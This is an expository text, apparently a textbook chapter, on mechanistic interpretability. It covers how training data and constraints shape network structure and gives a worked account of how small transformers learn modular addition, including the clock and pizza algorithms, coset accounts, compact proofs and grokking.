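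The dip neuron in the hypothetical bracket network, which activates when the depth goes negative, can have a function on Cummins's account that it lacks on Wright's. Suppose it formed in a network trained on the strings of Li and colleagues, which never have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. The neuron contributes to the network's capacity to reject `())(`, so it has that function for Cummins, but not for Wright, because the training data contained no such string. Perhaps the neuron lowered the loss early in training by helping to reject strings such as `()))`, before the network could count reliably, in which case rejecting `())(` is a side effect.

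Daniel Dennett's *design stance* is the strategy of predicting what a thing will do by assuming it works as its designer intended. For example, we expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time without looking inside it. No person designed the parts of a trained network, so the training process is the nearest thing it has to a designer. Treating training as the designer supports predictions about inputs like the training examples, but gives much less support for predictions about other inputs.

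Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin warned biologists in 1979 against finding a purpose for every trait. When a builder rests a dome on arches, triangular spaces appear between the arches as a by-product. Gould and Lewontin call these spaces spandrels. In St Mark's in Venice, mosaics fill the spandrels so well that a visitor might think the architect had designed the building around these spaces. Neural networks have by-products too. Heap and colleagues found a feature for the word "trainers" in an untrained model, so that feature needs no explanation of why training built it.

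### Starting from the task

One way to avoid inventing a purpose is to work out what structure a task requires before looking inside the network. Shai, Marzen and colleagues did this for next-token prediction in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024). They trained transformers on sequences from *hidden Markov models*, which have a few states that an observer can't see. At each step, a hidden Markov model moves between states and emits a token, with fixed probabilities.

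One of their examples repeats the pattern 0, 1, R, where R is 0 or 1 at random. Its three states correspond to which of these comes next. An observer who starts at an unknown point gives each state a probability of 1/3, then updates these probabilities, η, after every token x:

new η = η T(x) / (sum of the entries of η T(x))

Entry (i, j) of the matrix T(x) is the probability that the process, in state i, emits x and moves to state j. Suppose the first token is 1. The probability that the process was in the "1 next" state and emitted 1 is 1/3 × 1, and the probability that it was in the "R next" state and emitted 1 is 1/3 × 1/2. Dividing each by their total, 1/2, gives 2/3 and 1/3. Since the process changes state when it emits a token, it is now in "R next" with probability 2/3 and "0 next" with probability 1/3. The observer's probabilities for all the states make up its *belief state*.

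| Tokens seen | 0 next | 1 next | R next | Chance that the next token is 1 | Chance that the one after is 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

The best prediction for the next token is the same after "1, 0" as after "0, 1", but the best prediction for the token after that differs. Training scores only the next token at each step, but the network will soon have to predict the later token too. A network that carries forward only a summary of the past must therefore keep the two cases apart to predict optimally. A transformer can look back at earlier tokens, so Shai and colleagues could only hypothesize that transformers also keep them apart.

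With three hidden states, every belief state is a point in a triangle. For a process called Mess3, these points form a fractal. The researchers trained a transformer on Mess3, used linear regression to look for a matching plane in its 64-dimensional residual stream, and found the fractal there. The fractal emerged gradually during training and also appeared on inputs they had left out of the regression. When they shuffled which belief state belonged to which input, the regression sent every point to the centre of the triangle, so the method doesn't find fractals in any activations whatsoever.

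For Mess3, the next-token probabilities determine the belief state, so a network that represented only those probabilities would pass the same test. A process that emits two random bits and then their XOR can distinguish the two possibilities, because many of its 36 belief states give the same next-token prediction. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between belief states closely (R² = 0.95) and distances between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The arrangement was spread across the layers, with no single layer containing all of it.

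Infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same sequences, so looking for the states of any one of them may seem arbitrary. Researchers usually solve this by defining a state by what it predicts about the future. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning arrived at the same idea. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, extended the test to processes that no hidden Markov model with finitely many states can generate. Some of these can be described compactly using the mathematics of quantum states, though the networks run on ordinary computers. The predicted geometry appeared in transformers and recurrent networks, but networks with random weights fitted it badly.

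These networks were small, and Shai and colleagues had not tested in 2024 whether the networks use the belief states. Balcells, Lee and colleagues addressed both points in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), using six openly available language models. They gave the models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, most of which they had designed themselves, so the sequences are unlikely to have been in the training data. Linear probes recovered the belief states from the last 5,000 positions, with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. Some of that accuracy is not evidence that the language models had inferred the process, because for most types of process, probes also did surprisingly well on sequences in which each letter was independent of the others.

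The interventions are more convincing. In the last third of the layers, Balcells and colleagues replaced the belief state at the final ten positions with one from a different sequence. The models' predictions moved towards those the new belief state implies. Inserting a random belief state instead didn't move the predictions towards that target. But changing a belief state usually changes the next-token probabilities it contains, so the experiment doesn't establish that the models use the rest of the belief state. It also doesn't explain how the models learned to do any of this from ordinary text.

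### Starting from the constraints

The task specifies what information a network needs, but the network has to fit that information into limited space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studies this with a network that compresses a list of features x into fewer dimensions and then tries to rebuild it:

h = W × x

x' = ReLU(Wᵀ × h + b)

Each feature is zero with a certain probability, called its sparsity, and is otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The loss is the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance. With five features, two dimensions and no sparsity, the trained network kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it kept four, arranged as two opposite pairs, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon.

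A case with two equally important features and one dimension shows why sparsity matters. The network could use the dimension for the first feature and always output the average for the second. Or it could store both in opposite directions, with h = x₁ − x₂, and read positive values as the first feature and negative values as the second. This is perfect unless both features are active at once. If each is active with probability p, the average losses are

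one feature stored: p/3 − p²/4

both stored in opposite directions: p²/3

When both features are always active (p = 1), the loss is 0.083 for storing one feature and 0.333 for storing both, so storing one is better. When p = 0.1, the losses are 0.031 and 0.003, so storing both is better. The two arrangements are equally good at p = 4/7. This explanation depends on the ReLU, which removes the negative values that each feature would otherwise add to the other's output. It also depends on how often the features are active. The experimenter can change this in the toy network, which makes the explanation easy to test there, but nobody has a list of the true features of a language model or their sparsities.

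The architecture is another constraint. Bayes' rule takes the tokens one at a time, and each update depends on the last. An attention layer instead adds up contributions from all the earlier tokens at once. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) calculated the beliefs that a one-layer transformer trained on Mess3 should form under this restriction. Each belief is the starting belief plus a separate correction for each earlier token. Each step back in the text multiplies the correction by 1 − 3x, where x is the chance of moving to any particular other state. With x = 0.15, a token's influence should fall to 55% of its previous value with each step.

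The trained network's attention did fall off at about that rate. As the calculation predicted, its activations just after the attention layer formed a different fractal from the one for ideal beliefs. The MLP layer then turned this fractal into the ideal one. Someone who reasoned from the task alone would have expected only the final fractal.

Some structure comes from neither the task nor a lack of space. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, ran five independent three-state processes in parallel and gave the network a single token for each combination of their outputs. The network could track the probabilities of the processes' states jointly, which would take 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, or separately for each process, which would take only 5 × 2 = 10. Both allow perfect prediction. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of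 the variation in the activations. The main network had only 120 dimensions, too few to track the probabilities jointly in full, but networks with 480 gave similar results.

The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones. The observer can't tell which tokens are genuine, so beliefs about the five processes become linked, and keeping a separate record for each process loses information. The networks still compressed to about ten dimensions within hundreds of training steps. With a lot of noise, they later used more dimensions and predicted better. The training objective can't explain why they began with the less accurate arrangement. Shai and colleagues attribute this early preference to an *inductive bias*, a tendency of the architecture and training method to favour some solutions over others.

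The study also offers a rival explanation for why some directions aren't at right angles. In the toy model of superposition, features overlap because there are more features than dimensions. Within each of the five records, activations overlap because the contexts that produce them lead to similar predictions, so extra dimensions wouldn't separate them.

### Changing the training

Naomi Saphra's essay *Interpretability Creationism* objects that researchers often study a finished network as if someone had created it in that form. She proposes studying how a network develops, as a biologist would study how a species evolved, because a part of the network may be left over from an earlier stage of training.

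Networks trained to classify photographs contain neurons that respond mainly to one class of picture, and earlier researchers had ablated these neurons with little effect. In 2023, Ranadive and colleagues found that the neurons appear very early in training and then become rarer, and that ablating them in the early phase does hurt performance. Penalising them in that phase damaged the finished network, while penalising them later made little difference. The neurons that remain therefore look like leftovers from early training. A researcher who saw only the finished network might have called them useless or invented a purpose for them.

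In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues intervened on syntax in BERT, which learns by filling in missing words. During a short period of training, some of its attention heads begin to link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. The loss drops sharply at the same time, and the model's grammatical abilities improve soon afterwards. To find out whether the attention pattern causes the improvement, the researchers trained new models on

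prediction loss + λ × attention between grammatically related words

A positive λ suppresses the pattern and a negative one encourages it. Models that never developed the pattern didn't acquire normal grammatical abilities, which supports the view that the pattern is necessary for them. But models did better overall when the researchers suppressed it briefly at the start and then allowed it. The pattern evidently competes with something else useful early in training, which ablating heads in the finished model couldn't have revealed. However, the penalty also reduces any other information that passes between the same words, so it doesn't target grammar alone.

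*What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) uses a more precise intervention to study *induction heads*, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. These heads tend to appear suddenly during training, along with a drop in the loss. In small transformers, the researchers *clamped* selected activations, fixing them throughout training so that a chosen step of the head's computation was already in place. They found that three subcircuits have to develop together, and that their interaction produces the sudden change. The training data affects the timing by changing how quickly the subcircuits form.

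A simple product shows how gradual learning can look sudden. Let a, b and c measure how well three steps of a computation work, from 0 to 1, and let the loss be (1 − abc)². Increasing a lowers the loss at the rate 2bc(1 − abc). When all three are 0.1, the rate is about 0.02. If an experimenter clamps b and c at 1 and leaves a at 0.1, the rate is 1.8, which is 90 times as high. So each step develops slowly until the others begin to work. The loss can therefore seem to drop suddenly without any one event in the data or the network triggering it, though someone who watched only the loss might look for such an event.

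### Does the goal fix the structure?

Two networks can do the same thing in different ways, so the goal alone does not determine a network's structure. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with networks that each draw one picture by taking the coordinates of a point and outputting its colour. Every neuron also has a value at each point, so an experimenter can display what that neuron computes as a picture.

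Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose images they liked and software bred new ones by randomly altering the underlying networks. One of these networks draws a skull. Kumar and colleagues used gradient descent to train a network with the same architecture to draw the same skull, and the two pictures were practically identical. In the bred network, neurons represented recognisable aspects of the picture, such as its symmetry, and changing a single weight could open the mouth or close an eye. The trained network's neurons showed jumbled patterns, and changing one weight usually distorted the skull in ways that made no sense for a face. They call the trained network's structure a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because the network handles one regularity in several unconnected pieces, and entangled because one part affects unrelated aspects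 of the picture.

The skull shows that a network's behaviour doesn't determine its structure, but it is weaker evidence on whether the training objective does. Visitors to Picbreeder didn't set out to breed a skull, so the two networks differ in the goals that shaped them as well as in the method of search. Each network also had to draw only one picture, and a model trained on varied data may be under more pressure to reuse what it has learned.

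Other evidence comes from an experiment that keeps the objective the same. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reproduces this experiment, in which a network of 200 neurons learns to imitate a network of three. The researchers train the larger network twice, multiplying its output by a different constant each time. With a constant of 0.1, the neurons' weights grow and line up with those of the three neurons. With a constant of 30, the weights hardly move, although the loss still falls. Both runs use the same data and task, but only the first produces features that resemble the source of the data.

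The work on belief states also has a counterexample, a hand-built transformer that solves the XOR process perfectly without representing the belief states linearly. We can use the theory of optimal prediction to work out which distinctions matter, but it doesn't imply that a network must represent them linearly. Explaining the linear layout that Shai and colleagues found in 2024 therefore also requires looking at how gradient descent works.

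In a 2026 reply to Kumar and colleagues, Shai and colleagues presented their five separate records as a reason for optimism about representations. The two results are compatible, because Shai's concerns groups of directions in the activations and Kumar's concerns neurons and single weights. A network could keep five processes in separate sets of directions and still look jumbled when inspected neuron by neuron. Running both tests on the same networks would help.

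Simon and colleagues review studies in which networks with different architectures develop increasingly similar representations as they get larger and perform better, even when some are trained on pictures and others on text. This would make sense if the structure of the data largely determines what a good network learns. But a recent study found that the apparent convergence depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity.

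### What theory can explain so far

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues base their account of how data shapes structure on *singular learning theory*, the theory that Wang and Murfet used to choose training strings for their bracket networks. It predicts which solutions Bayesian inference will favour after n examples. Roughly, it favours the solution with the lowest value of

n × loss + λ × log n

where λ measures the solution's complexity. Suppose a simple solution has a loss 0.01 higher than a complicated one, and its λ is lower by 5. The simple solution wins as long as 0.01 × n is less than 5 × log n, which is true up to about 4,200 examples. After that, the more accurate one wins. So even if the data singles out the behaviour that the designers want, training might stop at a simpler approximation.

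The theorem is about Bayesian inference, and gradient descent doesn't have to behave the same way. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite one study in which it did something similar, with transformers first approaching a solution that worked on new problems, then moving to a more complex one that memorised the training problems. They also cite work on small language models, which first learn which word tends to follow which, then longer sequences, and later induction and nested brackets. They argue that people need to be able to predict a large model's structure from its data if they want to control powerful AI systems through training data, but they don't claim that anyone can do this yet.

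Simon and colleagues are more optimistic, but most of the successes they report concern overall quantities such as the loss, and few concern particular mechanisms. One of the clearest is the *deep linear network*, which has several layers and no nonlinear functions. Under certain assumptions, each independent pattern in the data has a strength s, and the network's grasp of it, u, grows according to

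rate of change of u = 2u(s − u)

If u starts at 0.01, the network has half learned a pattern of strength 4 by time 0.75 and a pattern of strength 1 by time 2.3. It therefore learns the stronger pattern first, in a fairly sudden step. This is an origin explanation because it derives the order of learning from the data and the training rule.

Deriving a mechanism is much harder in a realistic network. The loss of large models falls predictably as developers add data and computing power, but theorists cannot reliably derive the rate in advance. Simon and colleagues list several more basic open questions, including how to define a feature, what a theory of natural data would look like, and whether networks minimise some kind of complexity. For modular addition, theorists have derived much of what a small network learns by assuming that training maximises a margin, but nobody has a comparable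 derivation for the heads that GPT-2 small uses to find an indirect object.

### Recognising a just-so story

Without a derivation, researchers have to rely on suggested explanations, such as that the dip neuron formed because the network couldn't yet count reliably. Many other explanations would also sound reasonable. The table lists some signs that an origin explanation may be a just-so story, and how a researcher could test the one about the dip neuron.

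| Warning sign | Test for the dip neuron |
| --- | --- |
| The researcher thought of the explanation after seeing the structure | Train new networks and check whether the neuron appears before they can count accurately |
| It would fit an untrained network equally well | Look for similar neurons in networks with random weights |
| It infers the origin from what the part does now | Suppress the neuron early in some runs and late in others; only early suppression should slow learning |
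| It credits a property of the data without varying it | Remove every training string whose depth goes negative and retrain; the neuron shouldn't form |
| It cites a goal that other structures also serve | Compare networks that only count, and find out what was different early in their training |
| Its defender can adjust it to fit any result | Write down beforehand which results would count against it |

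The fourth test needs a control, because removing those strings also makes the training set smaller and removes every string with surplus closing brackets. The researcher should train other networks after removing the same number of strings at random, and should check the intermediate steps of the explanation, since these can be wrong even when the prediction is right, as Wang and Murfet found. If removing the strings in the fourth test eliminates the dip neuron, that would show that the neuron depends on them, but not that it first formed because the network couldn't yet count.

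## A worked case: a small network that does modular addition

On a 12-hour clock, five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, because 14 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 12. Adding two numbers and keeping only the remainder is called *modular addition*. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to do this with 113 in place of 12. Other researchers have since studied many similar networks, so we can follow the research from the first look at this network's weights to a theory of why training produced them.

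### The network and the target

The network reads two numbers from 0 to 112 and an equals sign, then gives a score to each of the 113 possible answers. It turns each number into a vector with 128 entries and has a single layer with four attention heads and 512 neurons. Nanda and colleagues trained it with weight decay on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions and tested it on the rest.

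The behaviour to explain is the whole set of scores, and the contrast is between the right remainder and the other 112 numbers. The input range is all 12,769 questions. A computer can run them all, so the explanation doesn't have to cover untested inputs. The explanation is at the level of attention heads, neurons and the directions between them, and it was intended to help track how the network develops during training.

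### Waves in the weights

Nanda and colleagues plotted the activity of heads and neurons for every pair of inputs and saw regular waves. To measure these, they used a *Fourier transform*, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. A wave of frequency *k* goes through *k* full cycles over the 113 possible inputs. Frequencies *k* and 113 − *k* are equivalent, which leaves 56 distinct frequencies.

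Random vectors would contain all 56 frequencies in roughly equal amounts. The trained network's number vectors contain only six in sizeable amounts, and the later parts of the network use five of those: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. One attention head varies at frequency 35, and the first neuron varies at frequency 42. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula with a single frequency accounts for over 85% of the variation in activation. These findings only suggest how the network adds, because a network could contain waves without using them to add.

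### Adding by rotation

The proposed algorithm treats each number as a position on a circle and adds numbers by adding angles. For each key frequency *k*, let w = 2πk/113.

1. Represent *a* by cos(wa) and sin(wa), and *b* by cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. Combine them with the identities
 cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
 sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)
3. For each possible answer *c*, compute
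 cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)
4. Add the results for the five frequencies to get the score of *c*.

For example, 50 + 80 = 130, which leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 113. At frequency 14, the number 50 sits at 700/113 of a turn, which is the same position as 22/113. The number 80 sits at 103/113. Their sum is 125/113, or 12/113 after dropping the full turn. The number 17 also sits at 12/113, since 14 × 17 = 238 = 2 × 113 + 12. The first identity gives the same result: 0.341 × 0.849 − 0.940 × (−0.528) = 0.786, which is the cosine of 12/113 of a turn.

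The cosine in step 3 equals 1 if and only if a + b − c is a multiple of 113, so 17 gets the highest possible value at every frequency. Another answer can come very close at one frequency, but none can do so at all five. The table weights every frequency equally, though the real network weights some more heavily.

| Answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
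| 17 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.712 | −0.367 | −0.651 | −0.692 | −0.969 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.40 |
| 33 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.59 |

With frequency 14 alone, the correct answer, 17, would beat 25 by only 0.002, and a little noise could reverse the order. The other four frequencies help by widening the margin to 2.41 over the best wrong answers, which are then 1 and 33.

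### Testing the account

The clearest evidence that the network works this way comes from its last step. One matrix turns the neurons' activations into scores, and Nanda and colleagues found that only ten directions in it matter, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency. When they read the activations along the cosine direction for frequency 14, they got approximately

44.6 cos(wa) cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa) sin(wb)

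The identity requires the two coefficients to be equal, and they nearly are. Across all ten directions, the terms that the identities predict account for 93 to 98% of the variance.

They then changed the network and measured the loss.

| Change | Loss |
| --- | --- |
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 neurons with single-frequency formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
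| Remove everything except the key frequencies from the scores | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten directions | 5.27 |

Giving all 113 answers the same probability produces a loss of 4.73, so without the ten directions the network does worse than guessing. Removing any one of the key frequencies also raised the loss considerably. The improvements in the third and fourth rows are small in absolute terms because the loss was almost zero to begin with, but they show that the network doesn't need what the researchers removed.

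These experiments leave a gap at step 2. The identities require multiplication, but a neuron only adds up its inputs and replaces negative sums with zero. Nanda and colleagues showed that the attention and MLP layers together produce the right products, without fully explaining how.

### Clock and pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls this algorithm the *clock* and reports that some networks use a different method. An attention head can multiply because it scales the information it copies by a proportion that depends on the input. The researchers therefore compared an ordinary transformer with one whose attention they had fixed at a constant value, using addition modulo 59 instead of 113.

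With constant attention, the network can only add the two inputs' vectors, which gives it the midpoint between two positions on the circle. That midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × [cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)]

For all pairs with the same remainder, the midpoints lie on one line through the centre of the circle. The network can therefore find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is closest to. The regions around these lines look like slices, so Zhong and colleagues named this algorithm the *pizza*. It needs absolute values but no multiplication, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and a pair of ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value. The two algorithms score an answer as follows:

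clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

In a pizza, the score of the right answer depends on the gap between the inputs. If our network were a pizza with the same five frequencies and equal weights, the right answer to 50 + 80, which is 17, would score 3.88, compared with 5 in the clock. For 50 + 54, frequency 14 would contribute only 0.014, because those numbers are almost opposite each other on its circle, so their midpoint is almost at the centre.

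Zhong and colleagues measured this dependence by dividing the spread of the right answer's score among pairs with the same gap by its spread among all pairs. A low value means the gap largely determines the score. The value was 0.17 for the network with constant attention and 0.85 for the ordinary one. They also compared the effects of slightly changing each input's vector. A pizza uses only the average of the two vectors, so the effects should be the same. They were 99% similar in the network with constant attention and 33% similar in the ordinary one.

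Fitting a formula to the scores is a weaker test. The pizza's extra factor averages 2/π, or about 0.64, and its square averages 0.5, so the clock formula accounts for (2/π)²/0.5 = 81% of the variance in a perfect pizza's scores. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports the same figure for artificial scores, and also for the pizza formula fitted to a perfect clock. A researcher who tried only one formula could easily mistake one algorithm for the other. Nanda and colleagues found that the clock formula accounted for 95% of the variance in their network's scores, more than it would for a pure pizza.

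To see what decides between the algorithms, Zhong and colleagues trained networks with attention between constant and ordinary. Networks with more attention tended to use the clock, and wider networks needed more attention before they switched to it. Some networks may combine the two algorithms. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy passed a strict test for circular number vectors, as did between 6 and 12% of the deeper ones. Zhong and colleagues left a detailed analysis of the others for later work, so a network that can do modular addition isn't necessarily a clock or a pizza.

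### Representations and cosets

We can also ask whether the trigonometry is specific to addition. The numbers in modular addition form a *group*, a set whose members can be combined and undone according to a few rules. Another group is S5, the 120 ways of reordering five objects, where combining two reorderings means doing one after the other.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposes one algorithm for all such groups. It relies on *representations*, which assign a matrix ρ(x) to each member x so that multiplying two members' matrices gives the matrix for their combination. The network turns x and y into matrices, multiplies them, and scores each answer z by the sum of the diagonal entries of ρ(xyz⁻¹), where z⁻¹ undoes z. The sum is greatest when z is the right answer. For modular addition, the matrices can be rotations of a circle. The diagonal entries of a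 rotation by angle θ add up to 2 cos θ, so the clock is a special case of this algorithm.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiments on S5 and reached a different conclusion. Their account uses *cosets*, which are equal-sized blocks that divide up a group. One block in S5 contains the 24 reorderings that move the first object to third place. A neuron receives one contribution from x and one from y, and these cancel if the combined reordering belongs to the neuron's block. Otherwise the neuron can activate and raise the scores of answers outside the block, so the network finds the answer by ruling out blocks.

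This can't be literally true of our network. Since 113 is prime, the only blocks are single numbers and the whole set.

### One algorithm for all of them?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks and pizzas are versions of a single algorithm based on the Chinese remainder theorem. This theorem lets us identify a number below 91 from its remainders on division by 7 and 13. If they are 3 and 10, the number must be 10, the only one in both cosets (sets of numbers that share a remainder).

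Because 113 has no useful cosets, McCracken and colleagues replace them with *approximate cosets*, which are groups of numbers that sit close together on one frequency's circle. At frequency 14, 17 is grouped with its nearest neighbours, 1, 9, 25 and 33. At frequency 35, it is grouped with 46, 59, 88 and 101. A neuron at each frequency can respond more strongly to that frequency's group, and 17 is the only number in both groups.

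They also calculated how many frequencies this takes. If a network uses *m* frequencies chosen at random with equal weights, then with probability at least ρ the right answer leads every wrong one by more than δm, provided that

m > [2 log n − 2 log(2 − 2ρ)] / [log(π/δ) − 1]

where *n* is the number of possible answers. For an even chance of a lead greater than a tenth of the maximum score, four frequencies are enough for 113 answers and six for 1,130. The number of frequencies in trained networks also grew with the logarithm of *n*. In networks without attention, McCracken and colleagues could replace the neurons in every layer with sums of simple waves and keep perfect accuracy. When they trained networks with 66, which has exact cosets, the networks preferred frequencies that match them.

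A later study, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), describes two-layer networks in related terms, as taking a majority vote among waves.

The clock and pizza accounts predict different scores for the same pair of inputs, so an experiment can decide which is true of a particular network. McCracken and colleagues don't deny that difference. They compare the two algorithms to versions of a search program that store their lists in different ways. Their account is therefore more abstract. It predicts roughly how many frequencies a network needs and which numbers a neuron groups together, but not which pairs of inputs will get the weakest scores. Someone who wants to find a network's least reliable answers still needs to know whether the network uses the clock or the pizza algorithm.

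A more serious disagreement concerns reordering. McCracken and colleagues believe the coset account refutes the representation-based one. They conjecture that networks use approximate cosets for every group, but their own experiments cover only modular addition. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that the networks they trained on S5 have both properties earlier researchers described, so neither finding refutes the other. They used compact proofs to test whether either account explains how the networks get the right answer.

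### Scoring an explanation by a proof

Anyone can prove how accurate a small network is by running it on every input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) reasoned that someone who understands the network should be able to prove it with less work. Their method, *compact proofs*, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi prefer, scores an explanation by how high an accuracy it guarantees and how short the calculation is. The proof has to allow for the worst possible behavior from any part of the network that the explanation doesn't cover, so a wrong explanation can lower the guaranteed accuracy but can't make the guarantee false.

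They tested this on 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Such a transformer gives a number more than three times as much attention as it gives the next smaller one, then copies what it attends to.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Try all 16.8 million inputs | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Treat the network's three pathways separately | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
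| Use the full explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, ignoring that some parts hardly vary | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second proof takes about four million times less work than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The last two take about the same work, so the difference in their guarantees comes from how much information about the network each proof uses. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee also tended to be higher for networks that fitted the explanation more closely.

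The main difficulty is that small errors add up. Part of the explanation treats the attention pattern as depending on a single direction, which is almost exactly right. But when Gross and colleagues made the same simplification in each of the matrices that produce the pattern, they had to assume that the errors combined in the worst possible way, and the guarantee became useless. The real errors mostly don't combine that way, but there may be no short proof of this. This would be a much bigger problem in a network with many layers.

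### Judging the rival accounts

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5 and proposed a third account that combines the other two. One representation of S5 uses four-dimensional matrices that rearrange five evenly spaced vectors, much as turning or reflecting a tetrahedron rearranges its corners. Each neuron deals with one ordered pair of these vectors, so a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons. In such a circuit, an answer's score depends only on how it differs from the right answer, so a circuit that gets one question right gets all 14,400 right.

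They turned this account into a proof in four steps:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the account exactly.
2. Find how far the right answer leads the others in the idealised network.
3. Calculate the most by which the real network could reduce that lead.
4. Count the questions on which the lead is larger than the possible reduction.

If the lead is 6 and the real network can reduce it by at most 4, the network's answer must be right. If the network could reduce the lead by 7, the question doesn't count towards the guarantee, even though the network may well answer it correctly.

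| Basis of the proof | Average guarantee | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Running every question | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Cosets | 0% | Not reported |
| Sets of vectors, all networks | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Sets of vectors, the 55% that fit the account | 91.7% | Not reported |

Wu and colleagues couldn't get a useful guarantee from the representation account either, because it doesn't specify how the neurons multiply matrices. Both older accounts describe individual neurons correctly but don't specify enough about how the neurons work together. For example, many sets of weights would fit the coset account and still give wrong answers.

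A guarantee of 0% doesn't show that an explanation is false. The researchers translated the coset account into a proof themselves, and they admit their worst-case assumptions may have been stricter than necessary. Their results are stronger evidence for their own account in the networks where it gives a high guarantee. In most of the networks where it failed, they could identify a reason, such as missing pairs of vectors. By contrast, the interventions that Stander and colleagues used gave similar results on a network that the coset account can't describe, so those interventions couldn't have exposed the error.

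The new account also explains why networks learn one of S5's two four-dimensional representations much more often than the other. The smallest suitable set has five vectors for the more common representation and ten for the other, so a complete circuit takes 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second.

For modular addition itself, Wu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Yip and others, which found that the neurons together approximate an integral. This finding helps fill the gap at step 2. It also gave bounds on a network's error, using a calculation whose length grows only in proportion to the network's size.

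### Why the network learned so late

Our network quickly reached 100% accuracy on its training questions while still failing most of the test questions. Its test accuracy rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this delayed generalisation *grokking*.

Nanda and colleagues used their explanation to find out what was happening during the delay. They saved copies of the network throughout training and measured each copy's loss in two ways. The loss with only the key frequencies left in the scores shows how well the rotation algorithm works by itself. The loss on the training questions with only the key frequencies removed shows how much the network relies on memorized answers.

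For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised answers and didn't use the key frequencies. From then until pass 9,400, it gradually came to use the rotation algorithm on the training questions, although its accuracy on the test questions hardly changed. Test accuracy jumped only after the network had built the algorithm, as the memorised answers disappeared between passes 9,400 and 14,000.

Weight decay seems to drive this process. Once the network has memorised the training answers, it can reduce the penalty on large weights by switching to an algorithm that needs smaller ones. With less weight decay, the networks took much longer to generalise, and without it or a similar penalty they didn't generalise at all. With enough training data, they generalised without a delay. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reviews further evidence from Varma and colleagues, who treated grokking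 as competition between a memorising circuit and a more efficient general one. They correctly predicted that a network that had generalised could later lose that ability, and that some networks would generalise only partly.

*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) argues that the algorithm is present even earlier. The researchers trained networks without attention on data with many wrong labels. They took the positions of the waves from the weights of networks that were right only 0.4% of the time, and used them to build idealised networks that were right 95.8% of the time. This is good evidence that the weights contained much of the necessary information. But the researchers supplied the form of the algorithm themselves, so the original networks may not have been running it.

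### Why waves?

Weight decay explains why the network stopped memorising, but not why it used waves, since other general methods of adding would also work. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, derived the waves mathematically. A network's *margin* is the smallest amount, across all questions, by which the right answer's score exceeds the highest wrong answer's score. Scaling up the weights increases the margin, so comparisons between networks must hold the total size of the weights fixed. With a very small penalty on weights, the network with the lowest training loss has close to the largest possible margin.

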